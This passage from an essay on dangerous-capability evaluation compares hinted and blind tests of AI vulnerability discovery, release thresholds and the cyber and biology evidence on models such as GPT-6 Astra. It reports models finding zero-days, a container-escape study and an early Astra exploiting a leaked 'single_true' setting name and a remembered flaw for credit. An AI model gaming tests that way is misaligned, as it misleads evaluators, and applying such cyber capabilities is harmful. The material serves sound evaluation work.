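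In the part of the study on context, four models worked under several conditions, with two runs of each. The minimal prompt did little more than ask for security vulnerabilities. The general prompt added a checklist of about 27 flaw types, advice on avoiding false alarms and a list of common ways around login checks. A third condition added a map of the code showing how functions call one another and where outside data enters. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run, with the share of the model's surviving reports that the later review rejected or could not confirm in brackets.

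| Model | Minimal prompt | General prompt | General prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise that context helps weaker models most. The severity-weighted yield rose by 86 per cent for Gemma, 36 per cent for GLM, 20 per cent for Composer and 2 per cent for GPT-5.5. But those figures compare the first column with the last, so they combine the effects of the prompt and the map. The middle column suggests that the general prompt produced most of the gain. Adding the map helped only Gemma, and the other three models found fewer flaws with it than with the prompt alone.

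The size of the prompt's effect is also uncertain. The general-prompt runs came from another part of the study, and for GLM they cost about $71 each, compared with $13 for the minimal prompt and $24 with the map. GLM may have found more flaws with the general prompt partly because it did more work. Results also varied a lot between runs. With the map, GLM found 29 flaws in one run and 55 in the other.

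All of this help passes the test. A program produced the map from the source code alone, and nobody had published the flaws. The general prompt does include an assurance that some of the suspicious files contain real vulnerabilities, but its author wrote it to be used on any program, much as OpenAI told its model that a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture existed. The published checklist does not list by name the most common class of flaw in the wider study, ways around guardrails and policies. GLM's score more than doubled without anybody giving away an answer, so a big jump after elicitation is not in itself evidence of a hint. GPT-5.5 also beat Composer with the minimal prompt but lost to it with the general one.

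Galea Curmi and Wilde then tried the scaffold on 21 old flaws from *CyberGym*. Here it fails the test, because they gave the agent the file that contained the flaw. Every model found one or two more flaws with the map than without it. With so few flaws, these gains could be due to chance, and they don't measure the agent's ability to find the right file.

### How Cloudflare narrowed the search

A scaffold can also produce instructions that look exactly like hints. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model wanders when asked broadly to find vulnerabilities in a repository. It does better when told to look for one kind of attack in one function, with notes on which data to distrust and what earlier searches covered. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent can usefully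 cover perhaps 0.1 per cent of a 100,000-line repository before its context fills up.

If an evaluator wrote a narrow request for a known flaw, it would reveal the flaw's location and type. But in Cloudflare's scaffold, other agents write these requests. In the first stage, agents read the repository, describe its structure and likely weak points, and queue tasks. About fifty agents at a time then work through the queue, each with one class of attack and a suggested place to look. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding, and lightly searched areas go back into the queue.

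This passes the test because nobody knows in advance which task will lead to a flaw, and Cloudflare pays for all of them. So Fort was right that a good scaffold can narrow the search, but a test that starts from the successful task still omits the search.

Cloudflare does not report success rates with and without the narrow tasks, so its account is useful as practical experience but is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Cloudflare also warns that a model asked to find bugs will report some even when the code has none.

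### Useful feedback and the news of failure

Many scaffolds tell a model that its last attempt failed and ask it to try again. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, measured how much each part of such a message helps. Their models had to prove hard mathematics problems in Lean, the proof-checking language. Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, attempted 167 problems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist, attempted 137 of them. (Thirty problems in both sets used notation that the checker no longer accepts, so no attempt at them could succeed.)

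For each problem, Li and Li took one failed proof and varied what the next prompt revealed about it. The model had four tries under each condition. As a control, they sometimes replaced the checker's error message with one from another problem, chosen at random or to match the real one in type and length.

| What the prompt adds to the request for a proof | Solved by Qwen | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover |
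|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| News of the failure | 33 | 35 |
| News and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| News, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| News, failed proof and a wrong error message (random, matched) | 26, 27 | 16, 12 |
| News and the error message | 41 | 30 |
| News and a wrong error message (random, matched) | 39, 47 | 32, 32 |

Telling the models only that a proof attempt had failed didn't noticeably help either one, and it seems to have hurt Qwen. Showing them the failed proof hurt both. Qwen copied that proof exactly in 16.6 per cent of its tries, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8 per cent. When Li and Li instead showed them a failed proof of a different theorem, the copying almost stopped and the scores recovered to 42 and 33.

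The error message did contain useful information for Qwen. When shown with the failed proof, the right message raised Qwen's score from 18 to 40, while a wrong one raised it only to 26 or 27. Most of this gain came from 50 problems where the failed proof used Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language. The message often helped by exposing the outdated code. An evaluator could have warned about Lean 3 code in every prompt without knowing any of the proofs.

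No form of feedback reliably beat a fresh start. In longer runs on 11 problems for each model, Qwen solved 62.8 per cent within 64 fresh attempts, 44.5 per cent when it kept its recent failed proofs and error messages, and 22.7 per cent when it kept only the proofs. With so few problems, the gap between the first two figures could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover solved 75.3 per cent with fresh attempts and 24.5 per cent when it kept its failed proofs, with or without the error messages. Both models are fairly small, and Qwen ran with its thinking mode off. Li and Li cite another study in which an agent built on frontier models, with library search and a managed memory, did better by refining its attempts.

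All the feedback is fair by the test, since the checker has no access to the proof, but it can still be poor elicitation. An evaluator who uses a retry loop should also try fresh attempts with the same budget, because the loop may make the model look weaker than it is.

### Scoring by milestones

If an agent almost never completes a long task, an evaluator would need a huge number of runs to measure its success rate. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed cutting the task into steps, called milestones, and starting the agent at each one from a prepared state in which the earlier steps are complete. For a task with *n* steps, the estimate is

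P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 done) × … × P(step *n* | step *n* − 1 done).

Suppose an agent has to rent a server, install a model on it, earn some money and pay the next bill. The evaluator runs it 20 times from the start of each step, and it succeeds 10, 8, 4 and 5 times. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

That took 80 short runs. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, 80 runs of the whole task would have a 45 per cent chance of producing no successes.

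Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough to measure directly. They used 100 runs of each whole task and 100 for each milestone. When a whole run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates were good, with only one task's true rate outside the 97.5 per cent confidence interval. When a correct final answer was enough, seven of the ten true rates fell outside it, and the method consistently underestimated success.

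Milestone estimates can be too low because the milestones describe only one route. An agent might skip a step, take the steps in a different order or find a route the evaluator never considered. If the agent in the example could also persuade somebody to pay the bill, and this worked 3 per cent of the time, its true success rate would be about 4 per cent, but the milestone estimate would still be 1 per cent.

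A hint has the opposite effect. From a prepared state, the agent can infer that the earlier steps are finished and correct, and often that the route leads to a solution. If a person prepared the state from a reference solution, it may also be tidier than anything the agent would have produced. Suppose that, working from its own untidy results, the agent would complete the last three steps with probabilities of only 0.3, 0.15 and 0.2. Its chance of success by this route would then be 0.45 per cent, less than half the estimate. The estimate is therefore too high if this is the only route, but still too low if the second route is available, because the true rate is then over 3 per cent.

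An evaluator therefore can't treat a milestone score as an upper or a lower limit, and the two errors may not cancel out. Højmark and colleagues' result mostly reflects the restriction to one route, because they started each step from the agent's own successful work rather than a person's solution.

They also tested a method meant to subtract the value of hints directly. An expert looks at several possible next actions from the model, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them, and picks the first that would make progress. If that action is number *i* on the list, the expert's help counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits. Even the model's own first choice counts as one bit, so an agent that needed no correction in ten steps would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. In the experiment, the estimates had little relation to the true rates.

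A record of zero successes at every milestone can be less reassuring than it looks. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones and ten failures out of ten at each. They ask how many attempts at single steps an agent could make with 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of finishing the task is still no more than 1 per cent. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has already passed. Both figures assume that the agent has no other route and is never more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared states.

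Milestones are more dependable for finding out where an agent fails. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing things from earlier in a task, mostly because it had never reached them. *CyberGym-E2E* found that agents were good at writing patches but struggled to find and trigger flaws, which lowered their scores on the complete task. A test that supplied the crash and required only the patch would not have revealed that weakness.

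### Repeated attempts

An evaluator can also give a model more attempts without telling it anything. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*. That chance is 52 per cent for seven attempts and 99.5 per cent for fifty.

Repeated attempts help only an attacker who can recognise a success. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being right, fifty attempts would produce about five right answers and 45 wrong ones. An attacker who picked one at random would be right 10 per cent of the time, the same as with a single attempt. If a reviewer accepted every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, about 53 per cent of the accepted answers would be right. A test that counts any success among fifty attempts in effect uses the evaluator's grader to pick out the right answer for the model.

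*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) examined 300 runs in which Qwen3.8-Flash looked for flaws in open-source software. Verifying a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as thinking of it. On average, an agent suspected 32 flaws and began to check 24, but abandoned 63 per cent of those checks and completed about nine. Models also reject some correct findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde re-examined 1,232 reports that models had rejected in their own reviews and judged 680 to be correct, although many of these duplicated flaws that the model had reported elsewhere.

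The attempts may not be independent either. At the other extreme, a model would solve some tasks every time and the rest never, and real models usually fall somewhere between the two. In the same study, a single run found 68 to 91 per cent of the flaws that a model found in two runs.

### When a bigger budget can replace a hint

Independent attempts are an inefficient replacement for a hint, because each extra bit of information in the hint can double the number of attempts needed. An agent that learns as it goes can succeed with fewer.

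Larger token budgets clearly help in cybersecurity, where agents can test their own work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 per cent of the tasks in its cyber suite required at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test that gives models little feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

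Whether a larger token budget can replace a hint depends on the model. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), a hint about the weakness helped both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens. With more tokens, GPT-5 did about as well without the hint, but the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks.

Sometimes a larger budget barely helps. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, yet much larger simulated budgets barely raised its score. More time and money also made little difference in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

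An evaluator can tell these cases apart by plotting success against budget, once with the hint and once without. If the unhinted curve catches up, the plot shows the budget an attacker would need to make up for not having the hint. If it levels off below the hinted curve, the model probably lacks something that more attempts of the same kind won't supply. The budget needed without the hint will fall as tokens get cheaper and scaffolds improve. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* suggests repeating evaluations as methods advance, but this lets a developer respond in time only if the model remains secure on the developer's own servers.

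## Release thresholds: which test fits which danger

Most release thresholds describe what a model would let some attacker do, and attackers differ in what they already know. An attacker working from a published security advisory starts with a description of the flaw, while one looking for an unreported flaw does not. How much a test should tell the model therefore depends on which attacker the threshold covers.

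### Known and novel threats in the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Kind of threat |
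|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Known |
| Biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, carry out the whole process for a regulated or new one without human help | Mostly novel |
| Cyber, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Either |
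| Cyber, Critical | Find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal | Novel |

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it has committed to halting development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

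The High threshold for cyber is the hardest to match to a test, because a vulnerability that matters in practice may be recently fixed or still undiscovered. OpenAI assessed the threshold partly with capture-the-flag exercises and *CVE-Bench*, in which every target has a flaw, so much of the evidence came from rediscovering known flaws.

Anthropic explicitly separates known and novel threats in biology. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the threshold for known weapons is significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The threshold for novel weapons is help that would let expert teams cause far more harm than past catastrophes. The Frontier Model Forum uses almost the same wording as the known-weapons threshold in its example of a capability that would be intolerable without safeguards. Anthropic's evidence included the two kinds of trial described earlier,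 one that involved reproducing a published procedure and one that involved writing an open-ended plan. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when it restricted access to Mythos Preview, and its policy did not require the restriction. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card's cyber chapter, the model had reached the top of nearly all existing cyber benchmarks and found zero-day vulnerabilities with very little human steering. Since those benchmarks could no longer measure how capable the model was, the vulnerabilities it found without knowing beforehand that they existed were more useful evidence.

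Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on the amount of harm and do not specify whether the threat is new. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold for biological and similar weapons concerns help to attackers with low to medium resources. The company also sets lower "alert" levels as early warnings. In February 2026, it reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert level for cyber but not the threshold.

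The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) lets developers define their own risk tiers. It lists automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation as separate examples of cyber risk. A developer needs a blind test to measure discovery, but can test exploit generation on a known flaw. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out the company's tiers for cyber and for biological and similar weapons under the code and a California law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, although it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise that framework too.

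### The cyber evidence on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical cyber threshold. The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ranges from tests with heavy hints to tests with almost none. The table also gives scores for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol where OpenAI reported comparable figures.

| Test | What the model got | Astra | Sol |
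|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A description of the flaw, the patch, and the program before and after it | 100% | |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code and a flag to recover | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | A goal, with no planted flaw or set route | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Expert-supervised tests | A goal, source code and standard tools | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | |

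ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 public flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into attacks. The score combines the model's progress over five attempts. Astra's memory of public flaws may have inflated its score. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but got full credit for exploiting a different public flaw that it remembered in the same program.

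OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded far more often than Sol on these and, in the process, found and used two previously unreported flaws. A description and a patch still give a model a large hint, however recent the flaw is.

The expert-supervised tests come much closer to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or influence its direction. Astra could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and turned them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack,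 which took another 12 hours. That request counts as fair help under the earlier test, because anyone who knew the two versions could have made it. The attack on the operating system took under 12 hours.

These are strong results, but the threshold requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI describes two successes from "several" such evaluations without giving the total number of targets.

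*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside security company Irregular on its own tests, is less clear-cut. Irregular built FrontierCyber from real software and hardware, and a model can succeed by using either a new flaw or a known one. Astra found several zero-day vulnerabilities that Sol had missed, but it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven challenges in the most difficult category.

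The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", and their test conditions differed. For example, Irregular's agents had no public internet access. OpenAI's own successes alone show that Astra can sometimes defeat strong protections, but whether it can do so in "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's framework allows for this judgement by basing the decision on all the available evidence as well as the test scores.

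OpenAI also restricted work with Astra before it was sure the model had reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that, after a few days of preliminary tests, it could not rule out that level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, 25 days before it announced that the model had reached the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for a conclusive blind test, the model would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

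### The biology evidence on the same model

OpenAI's main published test for the High biology threshold has known answers. Experts introduced mistakes into laboratory procedures and wrote 156 questions about them. OpenAI set 36.4 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as the level that would suggest a model had reached the threshold. Astra scored 48.4 per cent. This kind of test suits a threshold about known threats, but a model that answers an expert's question may still fail to help a novice who does not know what to ask.

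For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used experimental results that nobody had published. The thresholds in this table are preliminary.

| What Astra had to predict | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a harmless virus's shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the working of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well coronavirus surface proteins allow entry into the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
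| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

These tasks are still far from blind. The first gives the model 5,000 examples with their measurements, and the second gives it the measurements for about half of the mutations. In all four, somebody has already chosen the question and confirmed that an experiment can answer it.

OpenAI acknowledges that predicting the effects of mutations is a much narrower task than designing something new, and argues that a low score may therefore indicate limited Critical capability. That is a reasonable use of a hinted test. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a model that makes good predictions about harmless proteins may still be unable to help an expert create a new threat.

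An older test shows how easily a hint can slip into an evaluation. The model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was always correct, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some early versions of Astra inferred it from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true".

If every combination of the five, including none, had been equally likely, there would have been 32 possible answers. The name cut these to five, which revealed about 2.7 bits of information. A model that knew this could score about 20 per cent by guessing, below the 30 per cent threshold. Sol had scored 7.6 per cent and the final Astra scored zero, so the leak does not seem to have helped either. OpenAI has retired the test.

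### Matching the test to the attacker

The simplest rule is to give the model what the attacker would have.

| Attacker | What the attacker starts with | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits flaws that are already public | The advisory, and often the patch | One-day setting |
| Wants an unknown flaw in a particular product | The product's name and perhaps its source code | Zero-day setting on the whole program |
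| Will accept an unknown flaw in any of many products | A long list of possible targets | Zero-day setting across many programs, with the cost per discovery |
| Novice who follows an established method | Whatever is public, but little idea of what matters | Known-answer tasks, then a trial with novices |
| Expert who wants a new biological threat | Knowledge and equipment, but no proven method | Harmless tasks with unpublished answers, and expert review of plans |

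A hinted score is the right measure of whether a model can help the first and fourth attackers, but it is misleading for the others.

The hint should also match the information the attacker would have. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the Astra system card, gives the model a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. This matches an attacker who has found a public crash report, but it is too much information for one who has only a two-line advisory. A fair one-day test would use the published advisory, and the patch if that was public too. For the novice, the evaluator should not supply a list of the right materials unless a novice could easily find one.

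The same model can also pose very different risks depending on who uses it. CSIS compares an attacker's existing skills and resources to the lower rungs of a ladder, and AI can supply some of the missing rungs. A well-equipped laboratory might need only one more, while a novice would need ten. CSIS recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states, each run with and without the model. A single pass mark would be too strict for some of these groups and too lenient for others.

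### One model with two scores

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 vulnerabilities. When given the public description of each vulnerability, the model exploits 32 (80 per cent). Without the descriptions, it finds and exploits four (10 per cent). The developer has decided to add stronger safeguards to any model that scores at least 50 per cent.

| Danger covered by the threshold | Score that matters | Decision | Result of using the other score |
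|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on public flaws | 80% | Add safeguards before release | The developer releases a dangerous model without them |
| Discovery of unknown flaws | 10% | The model is below the line | The developer adds safeguards for an ability the model has not shown |

Neither score is likely to be on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 64 to 91 per cent for the hinted score and 3 to 24 per cent for the blind one.

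Most discussion of hints concerns the mistake in the second row, where a score obtained with hints overstates how good a model is at discovery. The mistake in the first row is worse, because a developer who counts only blind tests would release a model that can exploit four-fifths of published flaws, and many people are slow to install patches.

If the developer has both thresholds, it needs safeguards whatever the blind score is, but that score could still affect which ones. Under a policy like OpenAI's, for instance, a model that can exploit public flaws might be rated High, while one that can reliably find new flaws in well-protected systems could be rated Critical and require safeguards during development as well.

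The 50 per cent threshold is a poor choice for blind discovery, however, because an attacker needs only one good flaw and can try repeatedly. If each attempt on a vulnerable target had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At $200 an attempt, that would cost $4,400.

A better threshold for discovery would specify a budget. For example, the developer could add safeguards if the model has at least a 50 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in a named kind of software within a $10,000 budget. The model with a 10 per cent score might well meet that threshold, but it might fall far short if its attempts are not independent. The developer would need to repeat the blind runs on each target to find out.

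### What ten failures can exclude

Now suppose that the developer runs another model ten times on a blind task and it never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten failures in ten runs rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate above about 26 per cent. That is enough to put the model below a 50 per cent threshold, but a model with a 26 per cent success rate would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next ten attempts. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten runs about 35 per cent of the time.

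Excluding a success rate above 10 per cent takes 29 failures in a row, and excluding one above 1 per cent takes 299. The same limits apply to a set of different challenges if they are a random sample of the kind that matters. For example, Astra's failure on Irregular's seven hardest challenges would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 35 per cent on challenges like them.

Ruling out a danger is expensive if an attacker can make many attempts. If an attacker might run the model 1,000 times, and the developer wants to limit the chance of any success to 10 per cent, the success rate per run must be no more than about 0.01 per cent. To show this, the developer would need about 28,000 runs without a success. At $20 a run, roughly the average in the search that found the old OpenBSD flaw, those runs would cost almost $570,000.

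Ruling out a given blind success rate takes far fewer failures when the model has a hint. Suppose that naming the right file makes success 100 times as likely. Ten failures with the file named would then exclude a blind success rate above about 0.26 per cent, which would take about 1,150 failures without the hint. But nobody knows the factor of 100 in advance, and some hints make models worse. An evaluator could estimate the factor on easier flaws that the model sometimes finds blind, but the estimate might not hold for harder ones.

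These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a helpful expert could raise the true rate. The evaluator also has to fix the number of runs and the rule for passing beforehand, because, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn, choosing the rule after seeing the results invalidates the usual guarantee. They also show that a limit on the average success rate is too weak when attempts share a common cause. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of finding the right approach, and completes every step if it does but none if it doesn't. An evaluator who multiplies the average rates for two steps would get 1 per cent, but the true chance of completing both is 10 per cent.

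### Early warnings and false alarms

Hinted tests tend to show progress before blind ones. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach the High threshold. The following February, it released the first model it treated as High in cyber, so it had about three months' notice. A test of blind discovery in well-protected software might have shown little progress over the same period.

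A hinted score also partly accounts for better elicitation after release. OpenAI treats the best performance it can get from a model as a lower bound on what users may eventually get, because scaffolds keep improving. The hinted score roughly estimates what the model could do in a scaffold that searched every function, but it ignores the cost and false alarms of that search.

Acting on this early warning means that some models get safeguards they don't need. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including by people defending their own systems, and it limited access to the model's advanced cyber abilities at launch. It also estimated in August that monitoring models during development added about 20 per cent to the computing used for the monitored work. These burdens may be acceptable for a model that can break into a hardened browser, but they are harder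 to justify for one that can only reproduce a flaw after reading the patch, unless the developer is mainly worried about attacks on publicly known flaws.

Hinted tests also stop being useful once every new model passes them. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag test and *CVE-Bench* for this reason. Astra reached 100 per cent on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, so that test will not distinguish it from a stronger successor. Astra averaged 100 per cent and Sol 85 per cent on Irregular's smaller tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, but Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol on FrontierCyber.

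Blind tests cost more, and when nobody has a solution, a failure may mean that the task was impossible. Difficulty is also hard to predict. Irregular grouped its challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol solved about the same share of each group (14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones). Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, but did better on the hard ones (39 per cent) than on the medium ones (30 per cent).

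More seriously, a blind test can miss an ability the model already has. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model stays below the indicative thresholds on the automatic tests, the company's safety advisers may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. That rule is sensible for hinted tests with a low pass mark, but if the automatic tests were blind and used only ten runs each, the investigation could end just because the model was unlucky.

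The two kinds of test therefore work best in sequence. A developer can run cheap hinted tests on every model, starting early in development, and rule out those that clearly fail. It can then spend most of the testing budget on blind searches with the models that pass. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar progression through its three kinds of assessment. But a developer whose model is close to a threshold should strengthen its safeguards while the slow tests are running, as OpenAI did with Astra.

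### How publicity moves the line

Publishing a flaw moves it from the second row of the table of attackers to the first. Discovering it may have required an exceptionally capable model, but a weaker one can often exploit it with the advisory and the patch. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of the flaws when given their descriptions, but only 7 per cent without them.

AI has made it fast and cheap to turn a publicly known software flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had done this for Linux flaws in less than a day each, for under $2,000. Astra's later score on ExploitBench suggests that the best models can now do it for most well-documented flaws in one major browser engine.

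How quickly attackers can turn a patch into an attack matters because people take time to install patches. Suppose a company fixes 100 flaws a month, spread evenly over 30 days, and a customer installs each patch 30 days after it comes out. If attackers need 25 days to turn a patch into an attack, the customer is exposed to about 17 of these flaws at any time. If they need one day, the customer is exposed to about 97. Models that help defenders find flaws could increase this exposure for a while, because attackers can learn from each patch where to look.

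Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, make the problem harder to control. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months on cyber. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, so on that estimate open-weight models would have had similar skills by August or September. They would match Astra in about March or April 2027. These dates are rough, since an average gap on benchmarks may not apply to every skill. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a developer's restrictions on its own model give defenders a limited amount of time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this a "defender's window" and urges governments and companies to repair weak systems before it closes.

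Announcements can contain hints even when they leave out the details. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the products that Astra had attacked, and the methods it had used. Irregular also omitted technical details, but published the general type of some flaws and the kind of software they were in. These descriptions are much less useful to an attacker than a patch, but they reveal that such flaws exist and that current models can find them, which may persuade an attacker to search for longer.

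In biology, a novel threat becomes a known one when a scientist publishes a method for making something that nobody could make before. A model that could never have invented the method may still be able to guide a novice through it. The model would then be closer to OpenAI's High threshold, even though neither the model nor the wording of the threshold has changed.

Developers should repeat some tests after an important disclosure, even if they have not changed the model. OpenAI's examples of what requires a new assessment are all new systems or changes to an existing model or how people can use it. But the company also says it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests when necessary. A major public exploit or laboratory method should prompt the same reassessment, because it can add as much to an attacker's abilities as a new scaffold.

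OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, because OpenAI's model would then add less to the total risk. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This rule is reasonable for one model considered alone, but if several developers followed it, each could cite another's release as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

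### What an evaluation report should contain

For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its tests, its results in each category of danger and the reasons for its decision. CSIS asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the attacker, the obstacle the model removes and the human help the attacker would still need. To interpret a score on a discovery task, readers also need to know what the evaluator told the model and how much searching preceded each success.

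A useful report on the model that scored 80 and 10 per cent might look like this, assuming the developer also ran the model on the repaired versions of the 40 programs.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Danger | An attacker with $50,000 who wants an unknown flaw in common server software |
| Hinted result | 32 of 40, with the public description |
| Blind result | 4 of 40 |
| Information in the blind runs | Source code and product name; the prompt asks "whether" there is a flaw |
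| How the evaluator chose the targets | Every original program has a known flaw |
| Attempts | One per program, fixed in advance |
| False positives | A flaw reported in 12 of 40 repaired programs |
| All reports from the blind runs | 24, of which 4 were correct |
| Cost of the blind search | 80 runs at $200, or $16,000, and 120 hours of expert review |

From this, a reader can calculate that each discovery cost $4,000 and took 30 hours of review, and can see that these figures are too low for a real search, because half of the programs had a flaw. If only one program in 100 had one, the blind success rate on flawed programs would still be 10 per cent, but a search of 1,000 programs would find only one of the ten flaws and produce about 300 false reports. It would cost $200,000, well beyond the attacker's budget of $50,000.

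The Astra system card already does part of this well. It describes what the model received in each of the main cyber benchmarks, and for several of them it gives the number of attempts or compares success with the number of tokens used. It gives less detail about the expert-supervised tests, which were the closest to the wording of the threshold. For those, it gives the time each attack took, but not the number of targets tried, the cost or the number of false reports.

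Developers have good reason to keep some of this information private, since a list of targets could lead attackers to unrepaired flaws. They can still publish the number of targets and the total cost, and give the names to a government evaluator. The maintainers need the details in any case. Once they have released patches and given users time to install them, the developer can publish the rest.
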